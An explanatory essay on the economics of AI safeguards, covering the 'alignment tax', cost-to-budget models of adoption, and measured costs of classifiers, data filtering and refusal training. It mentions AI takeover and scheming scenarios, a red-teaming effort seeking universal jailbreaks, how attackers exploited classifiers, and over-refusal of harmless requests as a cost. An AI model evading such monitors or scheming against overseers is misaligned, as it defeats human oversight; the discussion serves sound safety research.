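# Why AI safety research may matter most when safeguards are costly but not prohibitive

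## What does it mean for AI safety to have a cost?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It produces safeguards, which are measures in training, testing, deployment or security that lower the risk of a catastrophe. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, pay outsiders to attack it before release, run a second model to monitor the first, or guard its files more closely against theft. All of these safeguards take money, computing power, staff and time, and some make the product less effective.

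One argument about research priorities is that making safeguards less costly would change the outcome mostly when their cost is high enough to put developers off but low enough that a reduction could change their minds. Developers will adopt a safeguard without much urging if it costs nothing, and none will adopt it if it costs more than they would ever accept, however well it works. The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "cost", which researchers have defined in several conflicting ways.

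### Compared with what?

The safety cost of a safeguard is what a developer gives up by building a system with it rather than without it. Researchers more often call this the "safety tax" or "alignment tax", alignment being the work of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative. According to its entry, the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the system's entire value, where the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

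The comparison of two versions goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he imagined two projects building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of success. The other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time, or two more years, whichever is less. He argued largely from analogy, writing that NASA had produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line, and that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These analogies don't measure how much longer a careful AI project would take. The rocket example also shows a problem with using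 the less careful version as the baseline, since nobody would buy a rocket built without that spending.

The phrase *alignment tax* came later. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Researchers have since turned the comparison into formulas. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the cost as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) made a closer comparison, between safety-trained models and copies of them with the safety training disabled. They gave both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because ordinary test questions rarely trigger the safety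 training. The cost is the share of cases in which a judging model rated the disabled copy's answer more helpful. A poor answer by itself may only show that the model was weak to begin with, so comparing two versions of the same model helps isolate the effect of the safety training.

A low measured cost can be a sign that safety training isn't working. Yoon and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little in certain languages, but only because its safety training was failing to engage there. A cost figure therefore means little unless we also know how much safety improved. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for this by defining "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The target is the highest failure rate one will tolerate on a chosen safety test.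 If one developer reports a 2% loss and another a 10% loss, the first may have set a less strict target rather than found a less costly method.

Many current papers use a narrower meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that a model loses when developers fine-tune it (train it further) on safety data. Under that definition, a six-month delay does not count as a safety tax, and neither does guarding a data centre. The narrow meaning suits experiments, but an argument about what developers will adopt needs a broader one, because a delay can deter a company as much as a lower test score can.

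### Three kinds of cost

People in the field still use the distinctions that Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, drew in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that LessWrong's *alignment tax* page lists under 6 January 2023. His examples, now dated, concern GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and InstructGPT, the version OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned baseline. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than its predecessor on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data into the later training. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises scores, which makes the tax negative.

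A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computation, and payment to the people who rate its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort and made up a smaller share of the development cost, although Leike expected companies to put bigger teams on bigger models.

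The *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, the delay was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could align a model in three, because it could reuse much of its data and code. He doubted that the delay would stay this short. He argued that more capable models will eventually need other techniques, especially once they do work that people struggle to evaluate, and that the developer will then have to build a new process.

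The kind of cost can matter more than its size. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares AI projects on performance, cost and date in imagined futures. In one, the first system to reach a certain level improves so fast that its owners gain control over what happens next. A rival system that is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another, AI spreads through the world economy over decades, so a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a permanent difference in price might be decisive.

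### Turning lost performance into computing power

Months, salaries and test scores can't be added into a single number. Leike proposed measuring lost performance in inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. If the aligned version of a model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned version's score on a task, the tax is T%.

The easiest way to use more compute on a question is to have the model answer it several times and keep the best answer. A developer that must always sample two answers and keep the better one pays for two answers instead of one, which is a tax of 100%.

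Leike's second example goes slightly wrong. Suppose the aligned model needs the best of four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. He multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%. By his own definition the answer is 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one answer each and ten take four, which makes 130 answers in place of 100. The figure of 40% includes one answer for each of the ten hard tasks that the developer would have paid for anyway. In general, if a model needs *n* answers on a share *f* of its tasks, the extra cost is

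*f* × (*n* − 1),

which gives 100% for the first example and 30% for the second. Nothing in Leike's argument hangs on the difference, but it shows how easily the baseline slips out of view.

The method is attractive because compute has a market price, but the formula leaves out the work of picking the best answer. A more serious limit is that the method works only if extra answers can repair the loss. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, asking it four times produces four refusals, and no finite percentage describes the cost. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* includes another conversion that might handle such cases better. It measures how much training compute the lost ability is worth at a fixed level of safety.

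### How often, and to whom

Some safety costs are incurred once, while others recur every time somebody uses the system. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence against people who try to remove a model's safety training by training it further on harmful material. The defence roughly quadruples the computation needed for each step of safety training, but the provider needs this extra computation only while aligning the model. Answering a question afterwards takes no more computation than before. By contrast, a second model that reads every answer before it goes out may be cheap to install, but its running costs grow with every customer.

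Which of two safeguards costs less can depend on how much people use the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce, that one safeguard costs $10 million in extra training, and that another adds 30% to the cost of each answer. The second safeguard costs $300,000 for the first billion answers. Its total cost reaches $10 million at about 33 billion answers, and beyond that the training safeguard is cheaper.

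Research is also a one-off cost, and often someone other than the developer pays it. Leike suggests that the alignment research community's whole effort could count as part of the development tax on AGI. If that effort found a method that kept working however capable models became, the expense would occur only once. He would not count it as a tax on today's models, because they do not need such a method. Similarly, researchers bear the expense of finding a cheaper way to implement a safeguard once, and after they publish it, every developer saves each time it uses the result.

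A developer that has paid in full for a safeguard at one level of capability may have to pay for it again at the next. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts two pictures of the future of AI safety. In one, people find a solution and can then stop investing. In the other, they devote a roughly constant fraction of resources to safety forever. He treats both as special cases of a tax that varies with how capable the technology is.

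The developer bears the whole delay from safety testing, but most of the ruin from a failed AGI would fall on other people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that in ordinary product development, the downside of safety testing is a delay or, at worst, a lost investment and some damage to the firm's reputation. With AGI, the paper argues, testing is key to whether the technology turns out valuable or ruinous.

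Private and social costs also differ in more ordinary ways. A company that delays a product for three months may lose its customers to a rival. That could be disastrous for the company, but society loses much less because the customers still have a product. When a model refuses a reasonable medical question, by contrast, the person who asked bears the cost, and the company notices only if that person stops paying. Judging whether a safeguard is worth having requires knowing its cost to society. But developers decide whether to adopt it unless a law decides for them, so predicting adoption requires knowing the cost to the developer. The argument about research priorities is a prediction about adoption, so "safety cost" in that argument means the cost to the developer.

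### The safety budget and the cost ratio

Whether a developer will adopt a safeguard depends on both the safety cost and the developer's safety budget, which is the largest safety cost it will accept in a given situation. The budget is a limit on willingness, so it need not match any line in the company's accounts. The cost ratio is the safety cost divided by the safety budget, and a safeguard is affordable when this ratio is 1 or less.

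The budget depends on the situation as much as on the company. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers could easily switch providers, but that a company might accept a far higher tax on AI systems it uses for its own safety research. Cost and budget also have to be in the same unit. A developer that would spend another $50 million on safety may refuse to wait another month, in which case the ratio that matters is the one for delay.

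Suppose a safeguard adds 30% to the cost of running a model and the developer will accept 20%. The ratio of cost to budget is 1.5, so the developer goes without the safeguard. LessWrong reports two responses to the alignment tax from Christiano. The first is to have the will to pay, which raises the budget. Companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The second is to reduce the tax, which lowers the cost. Researchers can do that by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easier to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers are building anyway. If research halves the cost to 15%, the ratio drops to 0.75. If regulation or public pressure doubles the budget to 40%, the ratio drops by the same amount, but the developer pays twice as much for the same protection.

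Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) divides strategy and policy work into two categories. In a comment on the post, the researcher Rohin Shah interpreted one of them as improving the ability to pay such technical taxes. He added that better coordination in general often helps with both this and handling AI's other effects.

The ratio simplifies a good deal. It treats adoption as all or nothing, but a company can implement part of a safeguard or use it on only some products. It also assumes the cost is known, whereas *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that people can determine the real cost only in retrospect, once they have found all their mistakes, and perhaps not even then.

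Leike applied the same kind of test to a much larger expense, a lasting solution to alignment. If the solution would cost X dollars to discover, including taxes, and humanity could raise Y dollars for it in time, what matters is that Y exceeds X. He concluded that unless the cost before tax is already very close to Y, the size of the tax makes little difference to the outcome, and lowering it is "mostly a cost-saving exercise".

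## Why would research matter most at intermediate costs?

Leike's point about humanity's budget for alignment also applies to a developer deciding about a single safeguard: a saving changes the decision only if it brings the cost from above the limit to below it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A developer will adopt a safeguard that costs it nothing, whether or not anyone does further research on the cost.
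2. No developer will adopt a safeguard whose cost stays above its safety budget after researchers have done all they can to lower it.
3. Cost-reducing research therefore changes a developer's decision only if the cost starts above the budget and research can bring it within the budget.
4. Researchers who want to reduce the risk from AI should look for cases like that.

The first two steps are premises about how developers behave. The third follows from them only when combined with the definition of the budget, because the first premise leaves out safeguards that cost something but less than the budget. Step 4 needs two further assumptions, that lowering the cost is about equally hard in every case and that each safeguard prevents about the same amount of harm once a developer uses it. If an expensive safeguard would prevent twenty times as much harm as a moderately priced one, working on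 the expensive one might be better even with only a slim chance of getting developers to adopt it.

LessWrong labels the extremes "No Tax" and "Max Tax" and expects the actual cost to fall between them. An intermediate cost wouldn't by itself make research decisive, because if developers will give up at most 2% of a system's value for safety, nearly every cost between the extremes is too high for them.

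The tax can also be negative, as Leike noted. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes systems whose safety properties help make them capable, so the commercial race toward more powerful AI would also push developers toward safety. A company that never gets round to adopting a free safeguard might still adopt one that makes its systems more capable. The first premise looks a little weak here, because a cost of zero gives developers no reason to adopt a safeguard, even though it leaves them no reason to refuse it.

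### Early versions of the argument

Christiano's undated essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* is perhaps the earliest explicit statement of this idea. It appeared on Arbital, a website that carried much of the early writing about alignment. The essay distinguishes technical solutions, which make safe systems efficient, from social solutions, which keep people from using unsafe systems even when those are more efficient. It concludes that most of the value lies in a "good" technical solution, rather than a "perfect" or "not terrible" one.

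Christiano defined a system's efficiency as the cost of the most efficient system for the same task divided by the system's own cost. A safe system at 10% efficiency costs ten times as much as its most efficient rival, and one at 90% costs about 11% more. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems but would probably fail to handle a tenfold gap. He therefore valued going from 10% efficiency to 90% more than going from 1% to 10%, or from 0.001% to 1%. Going from 0.001% to 1% would cut the safe system's cost a thousandfold but still leave it a hundred times as expensive as its rival. He also saw little need to go from 90% to 100%.

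Christiano feared large gaps because of compound growth. People who invest in a more productive but unsafe system can reinvest the proceeds, so their share of the world's resources keeps rising. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply their relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 every decade. Even a few people using unsafe systems would be enough to cause trouble, so the limit in his version applies to society as a whole rather than one company. Informal pressure might make up for a small gap, for instance if engineers prefer to work on projects they think are good for people. Blocking systems many times more efficient than the safe ones would take international coordination, which he compared to nuclear disarmament.

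The two figures are guesses, and they are far apart. Christiano didn't estimate whether society could cope if safe systems cost two or three times as much, which a researcher would need to know to pick a target. He did say that the target would change if one project had a large enough lead. A project that could take ten weeks over something its rivals couldn't do at all in that time might accept a tenfold loss of efficiency. Research that took safe systems from 0.001% efficiency to 10% would then be worth much more, because 10% might be all the project needed. He considered this scenario unlikely.

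In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) reach a related view from safety engineering. They expect the people who direct future AI projects to weigh costs against benefits when choosing safety features, and they argue that researchers can influence those choices years ahead by making the features less costly or more effective. They call this more realistic than looking for perfect solutions. But they don't identify a range of costs where this influence is greatest, so their argument supports cost-reducing research in general and does not settle step 4.

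People usually defend the second premise by pointing to competition. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard argument that a company that takes on a large alignment tax loses out to one that doesn't, so expensive safety cannot survive in the market. The post then disputes how often this applies.

### Choosing scenarios and choosing safeguards

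"Work where the cost is intermediate" can be advice about which future to prepare for or about which safeguard to build. In the first case, nobody knows how much adequate safeguards will cost, and a researcher may decide to plan as if the cost will be moderate because that is where the work would make the most difference. In the second, the researcher compares several safeguards with different costs and picks one that developers would adopt if it cost a bit less.

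Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic expected safety research to have an outsized impact in the intermediate scenarios, to be less necessary in the optimistic ones, and to do little to reduce the risk in the pessimistic ones.

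This argument resembles the one about cost, but difficulty and cost are different things. A training method might take ten years to discover and then add nothing to the price of a model, while keeping a dangerous model switched off takes no research but costs the developer everything the model would have earned. At the extreme of both scales, no safe version exists at any price, and the only safe choice is not to build the system. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also links the two in scenarios of intermediate difficulty, where it recommends both harder work on alignment and government measures that give the leading projects enough time to put the results into practice. Even if research solves the problem, developers still have to accept the delay involved in applying the solution.

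A researcher choosing a scenario also has to ask how likely it is. The blog post *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* suggests multiplying the probability that alignment is hard by the value you can get if it is, then doing the same for the case in which it is easy. An unlikely scenario can therefore deserve most of the effort. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* suggests a simpler rule, dividing the work in proportion to the probabilities. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, 75% of the work should go toward the hard case. This rule leaves out how much a year of work achieves in each scenario, and the argument about intermediate costs is that this amount differs greatly between scenarios.

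Under the other reading, probability matters less than what developers would do without the research. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, considered this in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023), a talk about how a company might handle a dangerous AI system it felt forced to use. For his own projects, he asked whether a new technique would be better than whatever the company would use anyway. He said this kind of forethought might have made his previous year's research twice as good, but not wildly better than if he had thought about the future for one sentence and then tried to do good science.

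The two kinds of advice can lead to different decisions. Suppose every adequate safeguard turns out to cost fifty times what developers will pay. Someone choosing among scenarios would have spent little time on this one, because research looked unlikely to help. Someone choosing among safeguards would accept the situation and look for partial protection that costs slightly more than developers will pay.

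### Cost before research and cost after it

Research changes the cost of a safeguard. Step 2 concerns the cost after that research, but people who call a safeguard prohibitive usually mean its cost beforehand.

The Effective Altruism Forum post describes a safety check that makes each action of an AI system cost 100 times as much. Running the check on every action would add 9,900% to the developer's costs, which no company would pay. The post suggests running it only on the small share of actions that could cause a catastrophe. If that share is 0.1%, the extra cost is 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. This depends on being able to tell which actions are dangerous, but if researchers can do that, a safeguard that first looked hopelessly expensive can become affordable.

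A safeguard's cost after research can also mislead. Successful research makes the safeguard affordable for developers, so someone looking back years later might see that it is inexpensive and widely used, and conclude that companies would have adopted it even without the research.

Some accounts combine the cost of research done in advance with the cost of applying its results. *Safety tax functions*, for example, adds up all investment in safety. Cotton-Barratt accepts this because he expects the two costs to be fairly closely linked in practice. But they need to be separated when asking whether a developer will adopt a safeguard, because if outsiders pay for the research, the developer only has to weigh the cost of applying it.

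Timing also affects the cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense, that developers of a technology make about 75% of the safety-critical decisions early on. Adding a safety feature late costs more than planning for it, and sometimes it can't be done, which leaves developers to release the system without it. The percentage may not carry over to AI. If the general pattern does, a research result that arrives before the design is settled could lower a safeguard's cost enough for developers to adopt it, while the same result a year later could be too late to help.

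### A model with a sharp limit

Let *c* be the safety cost of an adequate safeguard before research, and let *B* be the developer's safety budget in the same unit. Suppose research divides the cost by a number *r* greater than 1, so that *r* is 2 if research halves the cost.

Without the research, the developer adopts the safeguard if *c* is no more than *B*. With the research, the cost is *c*/*r*, and the developer adopts the safeguard if *c*/*r* is no more than *B*, which is the same as saying that *c* is no more than *rB*. The research changes the outcome when the second condition holds and the first doesn't:

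*B* < *c* ≤ *rB*.

If a developer will accept up to 20% more running cost, research that halves a safeguard's cost changes whether the developer uses it only when the safeguard starts out adding more than 20% and no more than 40%. The earlier example of a 30% cost falls in this range. At 15%, the developer would have used the safeguard without the research. At 50%, halving the cost brings it down to 25%, which is still more than the developer will accept.

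"Intermediate" is therefore a little misleading. Research matters most for safeguards that cost slightly more than a developer will accept, whether that limit is low or high. If a developer will accept only a 1% increase in running costs, halving a safeguard's cost can lead to adoption only if the safeguard costs between 1% and 2%. A safeguard that costs 10% would still be far too expensive. A developer willing to triple its running costs would already accept the 10%, so halving it wouldn't affect adoption.

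How far the range extends depends on how much research can reduce costs. A 1% saving helps only with safeguards already within about 1% of being affordable. The thousandfold saving in the selective check example would help with safeguards that cost up to a thousand times the budget. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything about developers and still disagree about which safeguards to work on, because one expects modest improvements and the other hopes for a breakthrough.

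### A softer limit

Real decisions are less clean. A company doesn't adopt a safeguard at 19.9% and drop it at 20.1%, and an outsider can only estimate the chance that it will adopt. A simple way to represent this is to let the chance fall smoothly as the cost rises:

chance of adoption = 1 / (1 + (*c*/*B*)²).

When the cost equals the budget, the chance is 50%. So *B* is no longer a strict maximum here, but the cost at which the developer is as likely to refuse as to agree. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from data about companies. It gives the following chances before and after research halves the cost:

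| Cost before research | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*B* | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.5*B* | 80.0% | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| *B* | 50.0% | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| 1.41*B* | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| 2*B* | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| 4*B* | 5.9% | 20.0% | 14.1 |
| 10*B* | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.9 |

To see why the gain is greatest at 1.41*B*, write *x* for the cost ratio *c*/*B*. Subtracting the chance before research from the chance after it gives a gain of

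3 / (*x*² + 5 + 4/*x*²).

The gain is largest when the denominator is smallest, which happens when *x*² = 2, or *x* ≈ 1.41. The denominator is then 9 and the gain is one third.

Research that divides the cost by *r* does the most good when the cost starts at √*r* times the budget. Dividing the cost by ten, for example, would do the most good at about 3.2 times the budget, where it would raise the chance of adoption from 9% to 91%. A very small improvement does the most good when the cost is almost exactly equal to the budget. That case is the most relevant for one more researcher or one more grant, which will rarely halve the cost.

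In the table, halving a cost of ten times the budget produces about four times the gain of halving a cost of one-tenth of the budget. Someone who must guess should therefore prefer to guess too high, at least in this model. But the gain at ten times the budget is only about a twelfth of the gain at the peak. To make up for this, an expensive safeguard would have to prevent about twelve times as much harm, or an expensive scenario would have to be about twelve times as likely. Either is possible, and the most effective safeguards may well be among the most expensive.

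The factor of twelve also depends on the shape of the curve, and squaring the cost ratio was an arbitrary choice. With the plain ratio, the chance of adoption would fall more gradually. The largest gain from halving the cost would be 17 points, and halving a cost of ten times the budget would still add 7.6 points. With the fourth power, which comes closer to a sharp limit, those gains would be 60 points and about 0.15 points. In all three cases, the largest gain occurs at a cost of 1.41*B*. The model therefore supports claims about where research does the most good better than claims about how much is lost by working elsewhere.

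Because the formula uses only the cost ratio, doubling the budget would give the same gains as those in the table. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer laboratory research over persuading companies or passing laws. If research helps most at intermediate costs, so does a given proportional increase in political will, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to achieve.

Reducing a safeguard's cost and raising the budget for it can together achieve more than the sum of their separate gains. If the safeguard costs four times the budget, halving the cost raises the chance of adoption by 14 points, from about 6% to 20%. Doubling the budget as well raises it by another 30 points, to 50%. If the cost starts out equal to the budget, the first change adds 30 points and the second adds 14. Technical and political work therefore reinforce each other when safety is expensive and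 partly replace each other when it is cheap. Christiano similarly wrote that strength on one front can make up for weakness on the other. He was surprised by how often he met people who thought social solutions were so dependable that the quality of the technical ones hardly mattered.

### When safety comes in degrees

Companies choose among many safety measures and can use more or less of each, whereas the developer described so far could only adopt an adequate safeguard or go without.

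Shlegeris's 2023 talk imagined a company called Magma that is close to building a transformative AI system. If Magma holds the system back, somebody else's AI may cause a catastrophe. If it uses the system as fully as it can, its own AI may seize power. Magma can operate somewhat less efficiently than its rivals, and it has to decide how to use that slack. It could use a less capable model, or train a model to imitate people's answers instead of rewarding whatever answers people like, a weaker method that gives the model less reason to deceive. It could also require the model to explain its reasoning more clearly, or keep it away from tasks where one bad action would be disastrous. Shlegeris later wrote that he had been too relaxed about this plan. He put the chance that it would end in an AI takeover at 10–20% and called that unacceptable except as a last resort.

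Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls the general idea the safety-usefulness trade-off model and examines its assumptions. For any amount of usefulness the developer gives up, there is a maximum amount of safety it can get in return. Plotting these best combinations gives a curve, which economists call a Pareto frontier. A bigger safety budget moves the developer along the curve, toward more safety and less usefulness. Research pushes the whole curve outward, so that giving up the same amount of usefulness yields more safety.

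As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer will accept a 20% slowdown in its progress and can choose among five safety measures. Each lowers the risk of catastrophe by a certain number of percentage points, and using part of a measure gives a proportional part of the benefit.

| Measure | Slowdown | Risk reduction | Gain if research halves the slowdown | Gain if research doubles the reduction |
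|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the most dangerous tasks | 0% | 2 points | 0 | 2 |
| Extra testing | 8% | 8 points | 1.2 | 8 |
| Clearer reasoning | 12% | 6 points | 1.8 | 6 |
| Training by imitation | 10% | 3 points | 0.5 | 1 |
| A much weaker model | 60% | 12 points | 0 | 0 |

Before any research, the developer takes the free measure and then adds the ones that give the most safety per unit of slowdown. Extra testing gives one point per unit and clearer reasoning gives half a point. Together they use up the 20%, and the total reduction is 16 points.

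Now suppose that research halves the slowdown from extra testing. With a sharp limit, this would be worth nothing, because the developer was already doing the testing. Here it frees four units of the budget. The developer spends them on the best measure it couldn't afford before, training by imitation, and gets another 1.2 points of safety. Halving the slowdown from clearer reasoning is worth more, 1.8 points, because the developer was spending more on it. In general, the value of a saving on something the developer already uses is roughly

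(budget freed) × (risk reduction that one more unit of budget buys).

In this example, savings on the measures already in use are worth more than a saving on training by imitation, which the developer could not quite afford. The last column shows that if research makes the free measure twice as effective, the risk falls by two more points whatever the budget is. The largest gains come from improving extra testing and clearer reasoning, which the developer has already adopted. The value of research therefore peaks less sharply just above the budget, and much of it now comes from improving safeguards below the budget.

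Neither kind of research helps the much weaker model, even though it offers the largest reduction in risk. Its slowdown would have to fall from 60% to below 24% before it was a better use of the budget than clearer reasoning. So the second premise holds in the example, but the first needs a qualification. A developer may adopt a free safeguard without further research, but research could still produce a better free one. The gains from testing that causes less slowdown also depend on the developer using the time saved for more safety instead of keeping the extra speed.

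Which model is more accurate depends partly on whether incomplete protection is worth having. Christiano noted that many futurists expect AI systems to be either almost completely safe or almost completely unsafe. If they are right, a measure that gets a developer halfway to an adequate safeguard may achieve nothing, and the sharp limit is the better model. But someone who doesn't know how much protection is enough can still value each addition because it raises the chance that the total is sufficient.

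Hendrycks and Mazeika lean toward the view that every improvement in reliability matters. Like engineers, they count reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For a risk that could end civilisation, they argue, no level of reliability is good enough to stop at, and the returns from adding nines don't diminish steeply. This argument assumes that the chance of disaster is the same in every period, so that each added nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. If the danger is concentrated in one short period, the first added nine lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1%, and the next lowers it only from 1% to 0.1%. By the measure used here, the benefit then falls steeply, from nine percentage points to 0.9.

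### The assumption that developers buy efficiently

In the example, the developer always chose the measures that reduced risk most per unit of cost. This is the central assumption of Shlegeris's model, and his Redwood Research post describes two situations in which it makes sense.

In one, the developer has the same values and beliefs as the person worried about safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. He calls this a "rushed reasonable developer". Such a company wants as much safety as it can get for what it gives up, so it will choose the most efficient measures by itself. In the other, the developer cares less about the danger but will make concessions to people who care more. For example, staff who are hard to replace might threaten to leave, and the company might agree to changes up to some total cost. If the staff choose the changes, they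 will ask for the ones that bring the most safety within that limit. The company's own view of the risks then matters less, because the people choosing the changes share the researcher's priorities.

In this model, research can push out the frontier without making any safeguard cheaper, by showing which dangers are real. A company that learns whether its AI is likely to be scheming, which means secretly working toward goals of its own, can spend its budget on the precautions it needs. A rushed developer may also spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, if further progress is worth less and less to it and so is easier to give up. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice, because advances soon spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

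The assumption fails when a company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because it will then favour the safeguards that please them, which may not be those that reduce the risk most. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly the more important ones. The company might pass over a cheaper and more effective safeguard for one that is easier to explain or verify.

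## Are cheap safeguards adopted without further research?

If developers adopt cheap safeguards without prompting, researchers can focus on costlier ones. Measurements in six papers show which safeguards are cheap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies models that Anthropic runs alongside its Claude models to block help with weapons, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies a later version. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tests models trained on a dataset with text about weapons removed, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does the same for text about biological threats. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues,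 2026) study reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, that were trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Safeguard | Model | Cost | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude, with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.7% more compute to answer users; refusals up 0.38 percentage points | Share of attacks blocked rose from 14% to over 95% |
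| Later classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% of the compute that the earlier classifiers used; 0.05% of requests refused | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 before |
| Filtering text about weapons (Chen and colleagues) | Medium-sized Anthropic research model | No significant loss on harmless tests | Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%) |
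| Filtering text about biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) | Research models with 6.9 billion parameters | Under 1% of training compute; no observed loss of unrelated abilities | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the topic |
| Training on short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5% | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Training on reasoned refusals (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.3% | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% |
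| Training on short refusals (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% | Safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5% |
| The same refusals, reworded by the model (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.7% | Safe answers rose from 38.3% to 96.3% |

The table measures the safeguards' drawbacks in different units, so it can't be used to rank them. A safeguard can take little compute to apply and still do a lot of damage. One of Huang and colleagues' training runs took ten minutes on eight graphics processors and cut the model's reasoning accuracy by about half. The later classifiers and the data filters come closest to having no drawbacks, so they offer the best test of whether developers adopt such safeguards.

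### How classifiers became cheaper

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack Anthropic's first prototype, offered rewards of up to $15,000, and estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. The team then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and still blocked over 95% of a set of new attacks. Its main drawback was that it used 23.7% more compute.

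The old system judged requests and answers separately, and attackers had learned to exploit this. For the next version, Cunningham and colleagues first switched to a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the classifier cost 50% more to run than the old system.

The team next stopped using the expensive classifier on everything. A smaller model read every conversation and passed about a tenth of them to the larger one. Because the smaller model cost about a third as much to run, the average cost of a conversation, as a share of what the larger model alone would cost, was

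1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

Screening made up 77% of this, so most of the compute still went to harmless conversations. With newer models and more efficient software, the system cost 28% as much as the original.

To reduce the compute needed for screening, the team replaced the smaller model with a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while it writes. They estimated that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations for each token, or piece of a word, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, and the finished system uses 3.5% as much compute as the original. If the original added 23.7% to the compute used to answer users, the new one should add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's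 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Other parts of the reported improvement are less impressive. Anthropic writes that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the original design refused only 0.073% of real requests, so most of the fall came before the new design. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with about four expected at the old system's rate. With numbers this small, the new system may be only slightly safer than the old one, but the saving doesn't seem to have weakened it.

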